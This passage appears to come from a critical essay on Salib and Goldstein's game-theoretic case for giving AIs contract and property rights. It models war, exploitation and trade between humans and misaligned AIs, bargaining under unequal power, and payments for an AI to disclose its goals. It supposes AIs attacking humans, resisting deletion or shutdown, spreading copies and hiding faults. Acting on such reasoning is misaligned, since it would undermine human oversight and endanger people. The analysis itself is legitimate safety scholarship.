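The result depends on how Salib and Goldstein chose to rank the payoffs. They assume that a successful attacker gains resources, that attacks destroy some of what both sides want, that striking is better than having to defend, and that mutual attack destroys the most. These assumptions are plausible, but others would give a different game. If an attack on a passive opponent brought only 2,500, because the AI was running power grids and factories that neither side could replace, the game would be a stag hunt and peace would be stable without any new rights. If mutual attack cost each side 500 instead of leaving it with 1,000, the best reply to an attack would be to give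 in.

Salib and Goldstein accept that such games are possible. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because theorists often use it to model conflict and because it is the hardest of these games to escape. That makes it a sensible test for a proposed remedy, but we can't infer from the table how likely a war with AI is.

### Protecting AIs without freeing them

One possible remedy is to give AIs basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted or given new goals without good reason. Humans could still make them work almost entirely for human ends. In Salib and Goldstein's second table, humans choose between exploiting the AI in this way and ignoring it, while the AI chooses between attacking and obeying.

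| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Exploiting is the dominant strategy for humans. The AI's best reply is to obey, since it gets 1,500 instead of 1,000, so the only stable outcome is that humans exploit and the AI obeys. This outcome is also Pareto-efficient, because humans get less in every other outcome. But it is unequal, and its total payoff of 5,000 is below the 6,000 from peace.

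Kindness would be dangerous here. If humans stopped exploiting the AI, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

Salib and Goldstein reject this remedy partly because it works only for some payoffs. The protections in effect transfer 1,500 points from humans to the AI, compared with the cell in the first table where only humans attack. The transfer must exceed 1,000, or the AI will attack. It must also leave humans with more than 3,000, or they will prefer to ignore the AI. A transfer can meet both conditions if humans get 5,000 before it, but not if they get 3,999. In the notation of the running example, with S = 0, the remedy requires T > R + P.

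They conclude that protections could not produce a safe equilibrium in the second case. This is true if each side must choose a single move, but if the players may randomise, Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. With a transfer of 1,100, the AI attacks about 9% of the time and humans exploit it about 91% of the time. A 9% chance of catastrophe is not safe, but it is much better than certain war.

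They also object that the AI would have little reason to believe the promise. The AI's entire payoff from the protections comes from humans, who could withdraw them later. If the AI expects this to happen eventually, backward induction gives it a reason to attack now. The problem is worse if AIs are becoming stronger, because humans may prefer to fight while they still have a good chance of winning.

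### Contracts and repeated trade

Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make enforceable contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI might provide a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. Today its owner could receive the vaccine and then confiscate the computing time or delete the AI.

They model a single sale without a contract using the running example's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The buyer would rather keep both the money and the goods, and the seller would rather take the money and deliver nothing. With a contract and a court to enforce it, if one side breaks the contract, the other sues, and each ends up with 2 after damages and legal costs. Performing is then the dominant strategy, since it brings 3 instead of 2 against someone who performs and 2 instead of 1 against someone who doesn't.

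Humans and AIs could not simply sign a contract never to attack each other, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But each small sale is enforceable, and the parties can keep trading for as long as both survive. If *n* is the number of rounds of trade, the choice between war and trade looks like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
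| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | 3*n*, 3*n* |

After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001 from trade, more than it could get by attacking. Peace is then stable and better for both than war.

Cooperation isn't the dominant strategy in this table, because a player who expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading. Mutual attack therefore remains stable however valuable trade becomes, and each side still needs some confidence that the other will trade. Salib and Goldstein say at one point that contract rights could make cooperation dominant, but later in the article they recognise that it isn't and call the game a stag hunt.

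### How much trade is enough

If *q* is the probability that the other side will trade, trading is better when 3*nq* is greater than 1,000(1 − *q*) + 5,000*q*. The table shows how high *q* must be.

| Rounds of trade | Total for each side | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | no amount is enough |
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 4% |

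At 1,667 rounds, even a 1% doubt that the other side will trade is a reason to attack. Trade becomes risk-dominant only after 2,000 rounds. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiments, every group of students reached a high level of cooperation only when the confidence in the other player needed to justify cooperating was 16%, which would take about 3,400 rounds in this game. However, experiments with students playing for small sums are a poor guide to a war with AI.

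In these figures, a gain in the distant future counts as much as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein note that discounting would generally increase the number of rounds needed. But if the discount factor, δ, is too low, no number of rounds is enough. Endless trade at 3 points a round is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. With δ = 0.999, it is worth 3,000, and the players again face the original prisoner's dilemma. Risk dominance requires δ to be above 0.9995.

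Whether a δ of 0.9994 is demanding depends on the length of a round. If a round lasts a day, this δ means valuing next year at about 80% of this year, which is fairly impatient. If a round lasts a year, the figure is 99.94%, and few governments or companies value next year that highly. The required δ also depends on the value of each round, and at 300 points a round it would be only 0.94. Courts might struggle to enforce such large bargains, but a single round could contain many small contracts between different people and AIs.

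In the model, the payoff from an attack also replaces everything the attacker has earned from trade. If the attacker kept those earnings, the condition on δ would stay the same in an open-ended game, because only future gains would affect the decision. But in a game with a known last round, the attacker would gain by trading until the end and then attacking.

In the appendix's example, stable trade depends on attackers losing the points they earned in earlier rounds. The players can trade for three rounds, and each earns 4 points a round. A player who attacks a trading partner ends with 10 points in total, and each gets 2 if both attack. Trading in all three rounds earns 12, so neither player wants to attack, even in the last round. But if attackers could keep the 8 points from the first two rounds, attacking in the third would bring their total to 18. Backward induction would then lead to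 an attack in the first round.

Salib and Goldstein state that mutual cooperation is the unique risk-dominant outcome of this example, but the usual test gives a tie. Against an opponent who is equally likely to attack or trade, attacking averages (2 + 10)/2 = 6 and trading averages (0 + 12)/2 = 6. A fourth round would break the tie in favour of trade, so the mistake doesn't affect the main argument.

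A more serious difficulty is that trade also makes the other side richer, which increases the reward for attacking it. In the model, the prize for attacking stays at 5,000 points however long the two sides have traded. Suppose δ is 0.9998, so that future trade is always worth 15,000 points, and that both sides save what they earn. After 3,334 rounds, the other side has saved just over 10,000 points. If an attacker could seize all of these savings as well as the original prize, it would gain more by attacking than by trading. Each side could foresee this and would have a reason to strike earlier. Salib and Goldstein would reply that war destroys much of what the attacker hopes to seize, and people and AIs may also want different things.

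They also point to evidence that trade reduces violence between people. A 1999 review by Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as linking it with conflict. In a randomised experiment by Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. The experiment is good evidence about those voters, but many of the correlations between trade and peace could arise because peaceful countries find it easier to trade. Both sides in all these cases were human, neither could copy itself, and neither expected the other's labour to become worthless.

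### What a stronger AI could demand

Differences in power can't be seen from equal payoffs. To show why the two sides might compromise, Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has a 50% chance of winning. Each side's expected share is therefore 40% of the original resources. Both sides would do better under any peaceful split that gives each more than 40%, so humans could get anything between 40% and 60%.

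Now suppose the AI has a 90% chance of winning. It expects 72% from war and humans expect 8%. Peace is still better for both, but humans will now get between 8% and 28%. Every split in this range is Pareto-efficient, and an AI that followed Nash's bargaining solution would leave humans 18%. Gauthier, Rawls and Binmore disagreed about whether such a difference in bargaining power can justify unequal shares. The model shows only that both sides could prefer a very unequal peace to war.

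The destruction a war would cause protects the weaker side. If the AI could win 90% of the time while destroying only 2% of resources, humans could get at most about 12% of resources in a peaceful split. If war would destroy half of everything, they could get up to 55%. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest that humans invest in defences, including an emergency system that could stop the production of advanced computer chips, which would hurt an AI more than it would hurt people. The system could deter an attack without being perfect, but it could also go off by accident, and an AI might regard its construction as preparation for war.

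A peaceful split is harder to agree on when power is shifting. If humans know that the AI's chance of winning will rise from 50% to 90%, they can expect 40% of resources by fighting today and no more than 28% from a peaceful split later. A country that fears a rising rival faces the same choice, and Salib and Goldstein mention the First World War as a possible example. They argue that trade avoids the problem because it makes both sides richer, but this works only if the gains are large enough. If we ignore what humans earn in the meantime, total resources would have to grow by 43% before 28% of them was worth as much as 40% today, or fivefold if the AI left humans only 8%.

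Private law rights might make an AI stronger, since it could use its earnings to buy weapons, political influence or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would at worst delay a war that would otherwise happen at once. This follows from the first table, but not from the alternatives in which peace is already stable. Salib and Goldstein do recognise that a delay could be disastrous if humans might have won a war against a moderately powerful AI, but would have no chance once its rights had helped it become much stronger.

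To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid an AI from improving its own abilities without human supervision and from investing in weapons, and could require it to report how it uses its computing power. An AI with property has something to lose, so fines could deter it. They would base the penalties on how much a violation helps the AI gain power, because the violation may do no visible harm at the time.

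### Whether people would have anything to sell

Trade cannot keep the peace if one side has nothing that the other wants. AIs might at first trade with people for land, energy or computers, but this trade would end once the AIs had acquired those resources. Salib and Goldstein accept that peace would then depend on the value of human labour.

They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by leaving some tasks to others. In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but would lose $500 of paid work. Betty takes an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires her.

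An AI can copy itself, so its time may not be scarce in the way Alice's is. But the copies need chips and energy to run. If chips are scarce, an AI may want people to maintain its computers so that it can use all its chips for something it values more. If energy is scarce, people compete with the AI for it, because they need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong incentive to take the energy.

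Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. Alice will never pay Betty more than it would cost Alice to do the work herself. If Alice learns to finish the return in 12 minutes, the most she will pay falls to $200. If her hourly rate also triples, the most she will pay is $600. Salib and Goldstein emphasise the effect of the higher hourly rate and expect a more capable AI to gain more by delegating minor tasks. The effect of faster work could be larger if robots become cheap and fast enough. Working horses nearly disappeared from farms in rich countries once tractors were so cheap that a horse's work was worth less than its upkeep.

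Salib and Goldstein argue that people could have something to sell for longer than many expect, though they don't claim this will always be so, and that AIs would have a reason to invest in making people more productive. We can't yet tell from the evidence how long trade would last. If people knew that their labour would lose its value on a particular date, the end of trade would be predictable and peace could fail well before then.

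### Many people and many copies

The model has one human player and one AI player, but in reality a single company could decide to shut down its AI, and the AI might respond by attacking everybody who could help the company. As Salib and Goldstein point out, the company gets most of the benefit of the shutdown while the rest of humanity bears most of the risk. So a policy that is best for humans as a group may fail because it is not best for each company.

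Suppose that 100 independent companies, governments and AIs could each start a war, and each is 99% likely to keep the peace. The chance that all 100 keep it is about 37%. That is enough for a player who needs 20% confidence in peace to choose trade, but not for one who needs 50%.

Salib and Goldstein reply that models of war between countries also treat millions of people as one player, and that the law can coordinate people's behaviour well enough to make this reasonable. Copies of one AI system with the same goals might really act as a single player. That would make the model more accurate but the AI more dangerous, since millions of copies could prepare an attack together.

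Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs any right to reproduce, improve themselves or keep their activities private. It is unclear whether the law could enforce these limits, since Salib and Goldstein also expect a moderately powerful AI to be able to spread copies of itself over the internet.

Salib and Goldstein argue that the law matters because individual judges and police officers usually follow it even when another policy would be better for humanity, so somebody has to change it. Their argument responds to the possible objection that both sides will keep the peace without legal rights if trade is valuable enough, and will ignore the law if it isn't. Even if rights didn't affect the payoffs, granting them could show an AI that people intend to trade, which matters in a stag hunt.

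But the courts that enforce the contracts would be human institutions, so one of the two players would judge disputes between them. Binmore raised the same problem about human societies, whose judges have their own interests. Salib and Goldstein note that foreign companies cannot vote but can usually rely on a country's courts, because the country would lose their business if it robbed them. This gives people a good reason to treat AIs fairly while trade with them is valuable, but it gives AIs less protection when people are frightened.

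### Making deals with AI systems

Salib and Goldstein cite two proposals that would avoid bargaining with misaligned systems. Michael Cohen and colleagues want regulation to limit the development of dangerously capable AIs, and Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to train AIs to obey the law. Either approach would make deals less important if it worked. Salib and Goldstein ask what people should do if dangerous, misaligned systems appear anyway.

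Salib and Goldstein would grant AIs rights early, before the AIs are strong enough to threaten anybody. People could force a weak AI to work for them, so paying it would be a costly signal that they meant to cooperate later. Salib and Goldstein think the risk is small because people can still control weak systems. They suggest waiting only until AIs can use contracts to their own benefit, much as many legal systems let children cancel contracts.

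A developer could also make a narrower deal with a weak AI by offering it computing time in return for admitting that it has goals of its own. Suppose the AI has a 5% chance of a successful takeover worth 5,000 points and gets nothing if it fails. An attempt is worth 250 points to it on average. Humans lose 5,000 points if the attempt succeeds and 500 in damage if it fails, for an average loss of 725. Any transfer worth between 250 and 725 points would leave both sides better off, provided that the AI was sure of receiving it.

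If the AI isn't sure that the developer will keep the promise, the payment must be larger. An AI that thinks there is a 50% chance needs more than 500. If it thinks the chance is below about 34%, humans would have to offer more than 725, and no deal is possible. A deal that would benefit both sides can therefore fail because the AI doesn't trust the developer enough.

Such deals have practical problems as well. An AI with harmless goals might invent a confession to earn the reward, and a dangerous AI might confess to a minor fault and hide a serious one. Under present law, the AI couldn't sue if the developer broke its promise. A developer that expects to deal with many later systems is playing a repeated game, even if each AI makes only one deal. This gives it some reason to keep its word, because later systems may learn how it treated earlier ones.

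### Whether the AI's payoff matters morally

An AI could have goals, and therefore payoffs, without being able to feel anything. Salib and Goldstein imagine a system that only wants to discover prime numbers. It would have a reason to resist deletion, but deletion might not harm it in any way that matters morally.

How desirable each outcome is depends on how much the AI's payoffs count. The table shows the total payoffs in the models of war and exploitation, first with the AI's and humans' payoffs weighted equally, and then with only the humans' payoffs included.

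| Outcome | AI, humans | Total if both count | Total if only humans count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace without trade | 3,000, 3,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Humans exploit, AI obeys | 1,500, 3,500 | 5,000 | 3,500 |
| Only humans attack | 0, 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Only the AI attacks | 5,000, 0 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Both attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

If the AI has no welfare, the best outcome in this table is for humans to shut it down while it does nothing, and exploiting it is better than leaving it alone. If the AI's points count fully, peace has the highest total and also gives the worse-off player the most.

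We can also give the AI's points a weight *w* between 0 and 1. Peace has a higher total than exploitation if 3,000 + 3,000*w* is greater than 3,500 + 1,500*w*, so *w* must be above one third. Peace is better than a one-sided human attack if *w* is above two thirds. Someone unsure whether AIs have welfare could use the probability that they do as a rough weight. The question is less urgent if trade is valuable enough that humans gain more from it than from attacking, because peace is then better even if only human points count.

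Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral standing. Some require consciousness, some require the ability to feel pleasure or pain, and others think desires or goals are enough. On the last view, the system that looks for prime numbers might have welfare after all. Salib and Goldstein cite a 2023 study by Patrick Butlin and colleagues, which found no obvious barrier to building AI systems with the features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. But those theories conflict, so a system could meet the criteria of one but not another.

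Because of this uncertainty, Salib and Goldstein advise even people who care about AI welfare to argue for AI rights on grounds of human safety. They think lawmakers are more likely to grant rights that benefit people than to make sacrifices for AIs, and point out that most countries still allow factory farming although animals can suffer. Contract and property rights would also let an AI pursue whatever was good for it, even if people didn't know what that was.

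The safety argument for AI rights works while the interests of people and AIs coincide. It no longer gives people a reason to respect those rights if human labour loses its value or if AIs are too weak to threaten anybody, even though a being that can suffer needs protection most when it has no bargaining power.

If each copy of an AI counts as much as a person, enough copies could outweigh everybody alive, and the total-welfare standard might favour giving AIs nearly all resources. The worst-off rule would still protect people if they had the least. A standard based on rights might also limit copying, so that nobody could gain a larger moral claim just by multiplying.

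Salib and Goldstein say that people could withdraw AIs' rights if AIs became dangerous, and that the moral stakes would be lower than with human rights because people would have granted these rights for human safety. But if AIs have welfare, withdrawing their rights could harm them whatever the original purpose was. Easy withdrawal also weakens the promise, because an AI that expects people to revoke its rights in a crisis has less reason to trust them when a crisis begins, which is when peace depends most on trust.
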